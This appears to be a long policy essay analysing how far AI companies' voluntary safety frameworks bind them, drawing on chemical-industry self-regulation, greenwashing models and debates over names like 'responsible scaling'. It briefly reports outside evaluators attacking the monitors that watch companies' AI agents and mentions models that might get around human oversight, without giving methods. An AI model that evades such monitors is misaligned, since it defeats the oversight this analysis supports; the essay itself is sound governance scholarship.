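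*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when facilities kept the promise. Those with poor records were again significantly less likely to do so. Facilities followed through more often when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox's support for them, but both can be right if threats mainly produce promises from facilities that want the regulator to go away, while close monitoring afterwards affects what any facility does. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

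In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King has since listed what effective programmes share. They draw on pressure from government or campaigning groups, check compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. According to the buyback study, a company also needs a board strong enough to insist on follow-through. Companies with a good past record are more likely to keep their promises, so those whose promises the public most needs to rely on are the least likely to keep them.

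### How punishing exaggeration can produce silence

Outside pressure can also go wrong. *Greenwash* (2011), by the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, shows how with a mathematical model of a company that decides which environmental results to publish. The company can withhold a result but can't forge one, and outsiders don't know whether a missing result is bad or was never measured. An activist group may investigate, and it punishes a company caught publishing good news while hiding bad news.

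In a simplified example with invented numbers, a paint company has tested its two factories and found that one is clean and the other leaks solvent. The company's reputation gains 10 points for a factory the public knows is clean and none for one the public knows is leaking. It gains 6 points for a factory with no published result, because people guess that six in ten such factories are clean.

If nobody punishes exaggeration, the company earns 10 points by publishing both results, 12 by publishing neither, and 16 by publishing only the good one (10 for the clean factory and 6 for the other).

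If activists investigate half of the companies that publish a single result, and a company loses 10 points when they expose a hidden leak, the expected loss is 5 and selective publication is now worth 11. The company's best choice is then to publish nothing. The activists have stopped the exaggeration, but the public still doesn't know about the leak and no longer gets the accurate news about the clean factory.

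| What the company publishes | No punishment | Punishment, and the public gives 6 points for a missing result | Punishment, and the public gives 3 points for a missing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Only the good result | **16** | 11 | 8 |
| Neither result | 12 | **12** | 6 |

The punishment reduces only the reward for selective publication. Once that reward is low enough, the company publishes either everything or nothing, depending on how the public treats a missing result. In this example, publishing nothing earns more points whenever a missing result is worth more than 5, half as much as a good one. In the last column the public is more suspicious, so the same punishment makes the company publish everything.

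The example holds the public's guesses fixed, whereas in the full model people adjust them to how companies behave. If many companies with bad results stayed silent, people should trust silence less, though companies can still hide bad results this way as long as enough others really haven't measured theirs. Lyon and Maxwell saw this as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems, which track a company's results, because a company known to have the data cannot so easily pass off silence as ignorance. They also predicted that greenwashing would be most common among middling performers, which have both good results to advertise and bad ones to hide.

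*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), by Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, tested whether scrutiny affects selective disclosure by listed companies in many countries. It compared how many environmental indicators a company disclosed with how much of its environmental damage those indicators accounted for. A company that reports nine harmless indicators and omits the one that accounts for most of its damage has a large gap between the two. More damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This supports the view that scrutiny discourages exaggeration. But a company that discloses nothing has no gap either, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that companies have become more candid.

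### What carries over to AI companies

Safety frameworks have several of the features that made Responsible Care weak. Companies largely choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has reached them. As in the chemical industry, a disaster at one company could damage the reputation of all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The buyback study gives a reason to look at who can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations, and Anthropic's trust has no vote on releases.

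The disclosure model also applies to critics. If they attack every flaw in a candid system card and ignore companies that joined the Seoul commitments but published no framework, other companies may learn to publish less. Critics can avoid this by treating a missing result as a bad sign, especially when the company could run the test.

The statistical methods used to study policies in other industries do not work for AI safety frameworks. King and Lenox had yearly figures for thousands of facilities. A similar comparison isn't possible with a dozen frameworks, especially when the companies also differ in size, wealth and the models they build. Catastrophes are also too rare for yearly counts to be useful. Suppose a good framework halved a company's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. Over five years, twelve companies with good frameworks would cause 0.6 catastrophes on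 average, and twelve without them would cause 1.2. Five years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case.

Many promises in frameworks are also conditional. A company that has never paused development may never have built a model that required a pause. An unused pause commitment is therefore weaker evidence of decoupling than an unused buyback plan, for which researchers can count the shares the company failed to buy.

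Nuclear power is a closer match to AI, since it too has few companies and rare, severe accidents. Its success is only partly encouraging, because government regulation had reduced competition among nuclear companies, while AI companies compete fiercely and often give this as their reason for not stopping alone. The nuclear institute's assessors could identify problems before an accident by examining how companies ran their plants. Outsiders can do some of the same with AI companies by checking whether a developer finished its tests before release and had the promised safeguards working at release.

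## How to tell whether a framework binds its author

By checking whether a developer finished its tests before a release, outsiders learn about that one release. They can learn something earlier from the framework's text, before any model has put the company under pressure. A framework's binding force is how much it changes what the company does when following it goes against the company's interests. Even a strict-sounding rule has no binding force if it prohibits something the company never wanted to do.

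### What a promise has to withstand

A simple model helps to show where binding force comes from. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

Larch's developer has promised to hold the model back until its classifiers work, and the delay costs it sales. The developer could avoid the delay by breaking the promise and hoping that nobody notices, or by rewriting the framework so that the promise no longer applies. The expected loss from breaking the promise is the chance that outsiders detect the breach multiplied by the loss the company suffers if they do. Rewriting the framework brings bad press, disappointed staff and whatever trouble the company's own amendment procedure causes.

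Let K be what a company would lose by accepting a delay to keep its promise, L what it would lose if caught breaking the promise, p the chance of being caught, and R what it would lose by rewriting the promise. A company that cares only about these losses keeps its promise only if K is smaller than both p × L and R.

Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of noticing a breach, and the developer would lose $400 million in contracts if they did. Breaking the promise then costs $120 million on average, while rewriting the framework costs $20 million. The developer will accept a delay that costs $15 million, but it will rewrite the framework to avoid one that costs $60 million.

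| | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Cost of rewriting it | Most expensive delay it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original framework | 30% × $400m = $120m | $20m | $20m |
| An auditor makes detection likelier | 90% × $400m = $360m | $20m | $20m |
| Rewriting becomes harder, with no auditor | 30% × $400m = $120m | $100m | $100m |
| Rewriting is hard, but outsiders see little | 10% × $400m = $40m | $100m | $40m |

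Tripling the auditor's chance of detecting a violation doesn't strengthen the promise, because the developer can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Heavier penalties would fail for the same reason. Easy amendment limits how far even the strictest clause can bind the developer. Once the promise is hard to rewrite, the developer keeps it despite the $60 million delay, provided outsiders can see enough to make cheating risky.

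The model leaves out conscience, which gives executives a reason to hold Larch back if they believe it could help kill people. It also treats the cost of rewriting as fixed, though a company can rewrite early, when no product is waiting and few people are paying attention. Nobody knows the real figures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company suffers for walking back even a soft promise, and that how much it suffers depends on the circumstances. He was writing about Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which Anthropic went ahead with despite any such consequences, and which he thought had made future trust and coordination harder.

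### What to look for in the text

The first thing to look for is a measurable trigger, because a company that decides for itself whether a rule applies can avoid the rule without breaking it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks measurable, but applying it takes judgment. The company can reach the threshold by observing or expecting "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. By Anthropic's arithmetic, if better algorithms and more computing power would normally multiply a developer's effective resources by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply them by 81 (9 × 9), which is two years' growth in one. Somebody has to estimate the normal rate, work out how much of the increase came from AI, and judge whether the trend will continue. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

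This difficulty had practical consequences in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic announced in a share-offering document on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A system card dated the day before had placed its newest released model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July were already past an early warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Even with extensive private data, the two organisations could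 disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI sets scores for its screening tests in advance, but makes the final decision by what it calls "a holistic judgment". It has sometimes used this latitude cautiously, treating a model as past a threshold because the company could not rule that out.

The next thing to check is how firmly the framework's verbs commit the company to act. Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" in certain scenarios, and outside them "would strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet its legal duties, is firm that if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards. Even a promise that uses "will" can be weak. Anthropic "will strive" not to weaken its roadmap goals merely because it can't reach them, so it could try, weaken them anyway,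 and still have kept its promise.

A framework is also a weaker promise if the chief executive makes the decisions under it, because the chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Neither is independent of the company. The policy has one stronger rule, which applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve the risk report, so the trust can withhold approval in the situation where competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement. OpenAI's governance framework leaves the details of release decisions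 to the Preparedness Framework, under which management decides.

Outside verification makes breaches more likely to be detected. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not properly assess its conclusions. In other cases, it "will work toward" the practice. About once a year, it also commissions a review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time but would not assess whether the report was right. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts but does not commit to doing so.

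A company's assessment of itself is weaker evidence, though a clear test makes it more useful. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties the company ran between April and September. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal was never a hard commitment. Still, an outsider with the data could check this claim more easily than a claim about the threshold for automated research.

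A company should publish breaches of its framework as well as test results. Anthropic's risk reports must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report and any roadmap goals the company missed. Its rule on violations of the policy itself is looser. If an investigation confirms a violation that creates a material safety risk, Anthropic will tell its board but only "may provide public notice". Anthropic partly makes up for this by giving at least 200 employees the unredacted risk reports and promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI publishes its assessments when it launches models and reports some incidents to the authorities, but its governance framework contains no promise to publish departures from it.

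All of this mainly affects whether a company can break a promise without consequences, but a company may not need to break a promise it can amend. Anthropic's board must approve any change, in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can take effect on the day the public first learns of it. OpenAI promises a changelog, with reasons for material changes, "within 30 days of the update". It presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight", which does not clearly give the committee a veto. Neither company promises advance notice. Amendments can also tighten a rule. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic was considering another update in November 2026 to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

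Finally, a framework can specify a consequence for a breach. Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms a violation. OpenAI promises a remediation plan if it finds it has not adhered to the European code of practice. Neither company specifies a penalty for itself, such as a fixed delay to its next release. What the company loses from a breach then depends on how customers, staff, journalists and, where a law applies, regulators and courts respond.

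### Competitor clauses

An exception can undo a rule that passes every other test. The most important exceptions in safety frameworks are competitor clauses, which let a company relax its own rules if rivals go ahead without similar safeguards. Since Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026, its promises to delay have depended on what other developers do.

The current policy sets out three scenarios. In the table, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research. The last row follows from the other three but is not in the policy.

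| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
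| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one competitor has such a model and cannot show that it has contained the risk | No promise to delay |

The last situation is an ordinary race, with several developers close together and at least one of them careless. This is when the public would most want somebody to stop. The policy expressly leaves Anthropic still free to do so.

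Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely. The first two promises apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, who keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgement. The filing of 10 November makes this a practical problem. If a highly capable model is imminent, half of the first condition is met, and whether Anthropic has promised to delay depends on what it knows about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others.

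The competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps safeguards in place by default, whereas Anthropic's does the opposite. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it can confirm that a rival has developed or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, so they stay if OpenAI knows too little about its rivals to do so. Even then, it must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. From an outsider's point of view, this makes the clause better drafted than Anthropic's, although OpenAI still judges whether it has met the conditions.

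In the model, a competitor clause is an amendment the company wrote in advance. When it applies, the company can relax its safeguards without breaking or rewriting a promise, so backing out carries almost no penalty. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and this may well be correct. A customer still needs to know that whether Anthropic will stop depends partly on what other companies do.

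### The current texts compared

The next table applies all eight markers to Anthropic's policy and to OpenAI's governance framework.

| Marker | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Partial: some numbers, but estimates and forecasts decide | Partial: preset test scores, followed by judgement |
| Required action | Firm on reporting; firm on delay in two scenarios | Firm on release; less clear on development |
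| Decision-maker other than the chief executive | Only when the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Left to the Preparedness Framework |
| Outside verification | Compulsory for some risk reports; yearly check of procedure | Optional |
| Publication of results and breaches | Reports every three to six months; public notice of violations optional | Results at launch; no promise to publish departures |
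| Amendment with notice | Board approval, no notice | Committee oversight, changelog up to 30 days afterwards |
| Exceptions | Promises to delay depend on competitors | No competitor clause |
| Consequence for breach | Internal correction | Remediation plan for the European code; California law requires compliance |

Anthropic promises more about reporting and review, while OpenAI's framework has a clearer rule on release. Counting each framework's strengths would be a misleading way to compare them, because a promise is only as strong as the easiest way to get out of it, and both companies can amend their frameworks without notice.

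The evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI supports only a few of these judgements. METR noted that xAI relies on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily than a "holistic judgment", though a dangerous model may score low on the wrong benchmark. Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement, which is harder for outsiders to verify. All three companies have a rule for changing their frameworks, but such a rule can permit changes without notice. The evidence doesn't show how firm the three companies' promises are or what exceptions they contain.

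### Two documents for one company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have both a legal compliance document and a voluntary policy, so an outsider has to check which one contains a given promise. One ordinary reason for having both is that California's law and the European code define the risks they cover in particular ways, and a company may want its own policy to cover different risks. Anthropic also writes that it wants its policy to focus on the most central measures against catastrophic risk rather than list every obligation it has.

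OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons appear in both of its documents under different names. Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the definition of High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 follows the definition of Critical.

The two documents differ more over what happens next. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards for a Critical model apply during development too, whereas the governance framework mainly concerns models that OpenAI has deployed to outsiders, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The governance framework requires acceptable risk for deployment, but on development it states only that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" to continue. The competitor clause is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI has no stated ground for relaxing the legal governance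 framework because a rival is careless. But the governance framework does not put a number on "acceptable", so OpenAI could reach a similar result by judgement. The governance framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, although OpenAI is still working out how to assess that risk and prefers to monitor for it after release.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets out its promises to delay, the risk reports, the roadmap and the trust's powers over outside review. Breaking one of these promises would not by itself breach the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is the document that counts under California's law. A regulator would have to find the same promise in that framework or rely on another law, such as the one against deceptive marketing.

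A company stands to lose more by breaking a promise once it has moved that promise from its voluntary document to its legal one. The promise may be no harder to rewrite, though, because companies can amend their legal frameworks too. A hospital that asks Larch's developer about its "safety framework" should therefore ask for the document's title and the clause number.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

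In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to a stronger form of outside verification than its written policy requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

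Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

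Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level. A company that works with many "independent evaluators" may therefore have given only one of them the right to publish unfavorable findings without its approval.

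The limit on redactions matters because broader redactions have already made one outside review harder to check. For its November review of automated research, which was separate from the embedded team's work, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing "We redacted a lot". He acknowledged that this made the review harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too. METR still disagreed with the company publicly, saying the models might have crossed the warning threshold, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust.

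Access of this kind can uncover problems that no framework would mention. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The OpenAI exercise also involved an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection and may make it more embarrassing, though not procedurally harder, to rewrite a rule just before a release. Anthropic chose METR, and version 3.4 of its policy, from July, contains no promise to keep embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, outsiders can learn a good deal from the arrangement about Anthropic's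 present conduct, but less about what it will do if acting on METR's findings would cost it money.

### The case against rigid rules

A strict threshold can bind a developer to the wrong measure, because people who write thresholds for AI models are often guessing about systems that don't exist yet. Suppose that in 2023 Larch's developer had promised to stop work on any model that scored above 80% on a biology quiz. By 2026 harmless models might score that high, so the rule would halt useful work for no gain in safety. A model that could guide a novice through failed laboratory steps might never trigger the rule.

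Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, which Anthropic found made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. One round finished three days late because the staff wanted to improve it. The policy also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a model with six times the effective computing power, but Anthropic said it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its testing methods. Finally, the policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to copy themselves and act autonomously, but the company later decided that models at that level did not need them. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the early commitments, now regards the whole strategy of making such specific commitments as an error and prefers aspirational goals.

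These are fair reasons for flexibility, though the company giving them benefits from that flexibility. Each correction also made the policy easier to satisfy. An outsider can agree that a three-month deadline was too short and still not know whether six months was the best replacement or just a convenient one.

Discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how committed a developer is, even when the people who exercise it are wise. Imagine two developers whose frameworks both promise "appropriate" safeguards. One would give up a year's revenue to avoid a serious risk, and the other would not give up a week's. Until a serious risk forces that choice, they publish the same promises and release models on similar schedules, so a customer cannot tell them apart. Even when a developer does stop, the reason may remain unclear. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced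 AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. This is evidence of restraint, but the policy's promises to delay depend on private information about rivals, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy required the pause, and they can't infer that Anthropic would pause again.

In a companion post on the February version, Mowshowitz concludes that the policy depends on trust, since Anthropic can change the text at any time, and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That reasonably describes most of the policy's content on safeguards, but not its procedures. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports at least every six months and to commissioning a compliance review about once a year, and anyone can notice if a report doesn't appear.

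This suggests that a company does better to combine rigid and flexible rules than to choose between them. It can leave the scientific question, such as how dangerous a model is, to judgement, and be strict about who makes the judgement, what they publish and who checks it. It can also keep the freedom to correct a bad rule without being able to use that freedom to escape a promise. Larch's developer could let changes that tighten its framework take effect at once, and make changes that loosen it wait ninety days. If the classifiers then need another sixty days of work, rewriting the promise would not get Larch to market any sooner. The drawback is that a mistaken rule would do harm for up to three months longer than necessary, which the developer could reduce by letting independent directors waive the wait if they publish their reasons.

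## Names, wording and public legitimacy

Most people who hear about a safety framework never read its rules on delays or amendments. They know its name and perhaps a phrase from its first page, or that a head of government has welcomed it. A reassuring name does not commit a company to anything, and since 2023 critics have argued that the frameworks' names and wording reassure people more than the contents justify.

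### Who chose the names

The phrase "responsible scaling" was already in use when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed such policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) cites a press release by a California state senator, a speech by the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and a blog post by Anthropic. METR thanked the AI researcher Paul Christiano for much of the intellectual content, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". It defined "scaling" as any increase in what AI systems can do beyond what people had seen before, but gave no reason for choosing "responsible".

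The word "scaling" also drew an objection. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early 2024 policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the term "presupposes scaling of compute and capabilities by default". Yet METR's proposal included conditions for stopping, and even allowed for an indefinite pause if a model could bring about human extinction, so the name left out one of the outcomes the policy was supposed to make possible.

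For the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenAI called its policy a Risk-Informed Development Policy rather than a Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained that a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. That reason depends on a narrow meaning of "scaling", and Anthropic's first policy had defined the word to include algorithmic improvements. In December OpenAI settled on "Preparedness Framework". The Federation preferred this name because it conveys that a company must be ready for the risks of its future models, though OpenAI's reason may have been different. "Preparedness" can also mislead, because it suggests planning for emergencies that can't be prevented, such as earthquakes, whereas OpenAI builds the models it is preparing for.

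Anthropic named the levels in its policy "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, and said at the launch that it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for handling dangerous biological materials. It put chess programs at level 1 and Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic admitted that the analogy was limited and that it would be "building the airplane while flying it", because the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

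A second difference, more important for public trust, is who sets the standards. Laboratories follow government biosafety standards, but Anthropic wrote its own levels and decides which one a model needs. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that listing specific controls for future levels was "overly rigid", and it kept the levels mainly as names for safeguards already in place. Readers who associate "ASL-3" with biosafety laboratories will assume a fixed outside standard that doesn't exist.

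### Campos's case against "responsible"

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards and had studied safety rules in dangerous industries, argued in October 2023 that the name "responsible scaling" was misleading.

Campos's first premise is that people who hear "responsible scaling" will think the remaining risk is acceptable and stopping is not an option. He complained that the name presupposes the result of the safety test before anyone has run it.

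The second premise is about how to show that a risk is acceptable. In established risk management, a company first states how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates the risk of each, and reduces those risks until they fall within the limit. Campos's example was nuclear power, where the American regulator requires reactor designs in which core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years.

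His third premise is that the scaling policies skip these steps, because they set capability thresholds without estimating how likely a catastrophe is below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive in the real world on its own. Campos noted that "unlikely" might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, which makes an enormous difference when the harm is a catastrophe. He also attacked the competitor clause METR had suggested for developers that considered their rivals' scaling too dangerous, writing that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones.

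He concluded that the name misleads policymakers. If the risk of catastrophe was really 1%, "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate.

The third premise was largely right in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the frameworks, also found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly stated how much risk it would accept. The 1% figure has much weaker support. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers around him for the yearly chance that a level 3 system would cause human extinction, and they gave figures several times above 1%, up to 5%. He published no method, and himself recommended a proper exercise with independently selected experts. But his argument doesn't depend on the figure. If nobody has shown that the risk is acceptable, a name that implies it is acceptable lacks support, even if the true risk turns out to be tiny.

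The first premise is more doubtful, because "responsible" can also mean "more careful than usual". One forum commenter granted that building dangerous systems under such a policy might be more responsible than the default, but said this was a different claim from the one in the name. Campos offered no evidence of how ordinary readers understood the name. If all his premises hold, readers overestimate how safe the company's models are, but they may still have an accurate idea of how far the policy constrains the company.

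Campos proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He also wanted each policy to open by admitting that nobody could show it was sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. The word "voluntary" would have been informative. "Commitments" is now less apt, since Anthropic's policy includes goals and recommendations to which the company expressly does not commit.

### What the defenders conceded

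Christiano, who had done much to design the policies, also had doubts about the name "responsible scaling policy". In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he estimated that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but accepted that people could reasonably deny that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction was "responsible". He saw one advantage in the word, because a company that uses it makes an explicit claim and can be criticized if it can't defend that claim. But he thought it would be bad if the word gave people a false sense of security. He concluded that it "may not be the right name", though he cared more about the content of the policies.

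METR kept the name but changed the text around it. The original text, preserved in the forum post *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, METR edited its page in response to readers to say that widespread adoption of high-quality policies would significantly reduce the risk compared with business as usual, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough and were no substitute for regulation.

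Another, subtler change concerns what adopting a policy signals. A comment on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* quotes what appears to be the earlier wording, in which adoption should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when further scaling is too dangerous. In the edited text, adoption should "ideally" be a signal about the developer's "likelihood" of identifying the danger. The second version is much easier to defend, and it gives a customer less reason to rely on the policy.

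Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) defends the policies as a compromise. It discloses that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that the world would pause AI development immediately if it were up to him. Since it wasn't, he hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could at least agree on conditions that would justify stopping. He acknowledged that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, and said regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter. But he thought it wrong to fight an improvement just because others might mistake it for enough. A commenter answered that the policies aren't an improvement if people do make that mistake.

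Who is right depends largely on what governments would have done without the voluntary policies. Campos expected companies to push for a weak version and policymakers to be unable to tell it from a strong one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its policy, expected governments to build on the policies. His *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which most companies have accepted a standard and a few are pressing ahead without it. California's SB 53 has since made frameworks compulsory for large developers. That supports Hubinger's view, but it doesn't show that the law is stricter than it would have been if the companies had published nothing.

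The title of Hubinger's post, "RSPs are pauses done right", gives the policies an even bolder name than "responsible scaling". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. In early 2025, a reviewer of the post objected that voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company stop on its own, so only policies backed by regulation might deserve the title. Hubinger replied that his plan had included government regulation from its second step. The reviewer agreed, but still thought the title implied a conclusion that wasn't quite right.

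In the argument over "responsible scaling", critics had likewise attacked the name while defenders pointed to the text. Akash Wasil, another critic, thought suspicion was reasonable when companies asked to keep scaling and said "we'll brand it as this nice catchy thing called Responsible Scaling". Campos noticed that because METR's general proposal existed alongside each company's own policy, supporters could answer criticism of a weak policy by describing a strong one.

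### Do the frameworks hide the hard problems?

A framework's title is short, so a company can reasonably leave the qualifications to the text. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) argues that the text often lacks them too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, published the paper, though the views are the authors' own. It examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and charges that the companies "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems".

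As part of their method, Collman and colleagues quoted sentences and inserted the words they thought were missing. Google DeepMind, for example, described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse", and they changed this to models that "{we assess to} pose" such risks. The change matters when testing misses a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can help someone build a pathogen and its testers don't notice. According to the original sentence, the model gets the safeguards because it poses the risk, but the developer will apply them only to models it has identified as dangerous. Meta's framework has the same defect, since it describes thresholds that prompt the company to act, although only test results can do that.

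xAI wrote that safeguards are adequate "only if" its model's scores on the relevant benchmarks are within stated limits. Strictly, this means good scores are necessary but not sufficient. Collman and colleagues compare this to saying that you can drive to London only if you have a car, though having a car won't help if there is an ocean in the way. A hurried reader could easily take xAI to mean that good scores prove the safeguards adequate.

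Other quotations support the charge less well. Collman and colleagues inserted "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate for its current models, but few readers would think Anthropic was reporting anyone else's opinion. They also quoted OpenAI's promise to test against the worst case "we know of" and Google DeepMind's analysis of "foreseeable" paths to harm. Their demand that the companies allow for dangers nobody has foreseen is fair, but a company that writes "we know of" has disclosed the limit, and Collman and colleagues accept that this is better than omitting it.

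Their best evidence about Anthropic is that two passages conflict. In one, Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was evaluating every threat that posed a substantial risk. In another, it left highly persuasive AI models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. To reconcile the two, Anthropic would have to show that the risk from persuasive models is small, which it can't do by saying that it doesn't understand them well enough.

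These examples support a narrower charge than the one Collman and colleagues made. Several frameworks did describe tests as though they reliably detected danger. Showing that companies do this systematically would require counting the qualified and unqualified statements, and Collman and colleagues offered only illustrations. "Hide" also suggests intent. They suspected commercial pressure, but conceded that they could "only guess" how much was due to honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning or "cynical craft". OpenAI has since replaced the December 2023 text they used, and the xAI text was labelled as an early draft.

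They also repeated Campos's complaint about numbers. None of the five frameworks set out a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, whereas NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. They argued that even a rough guess would help, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

### From commitments to goals

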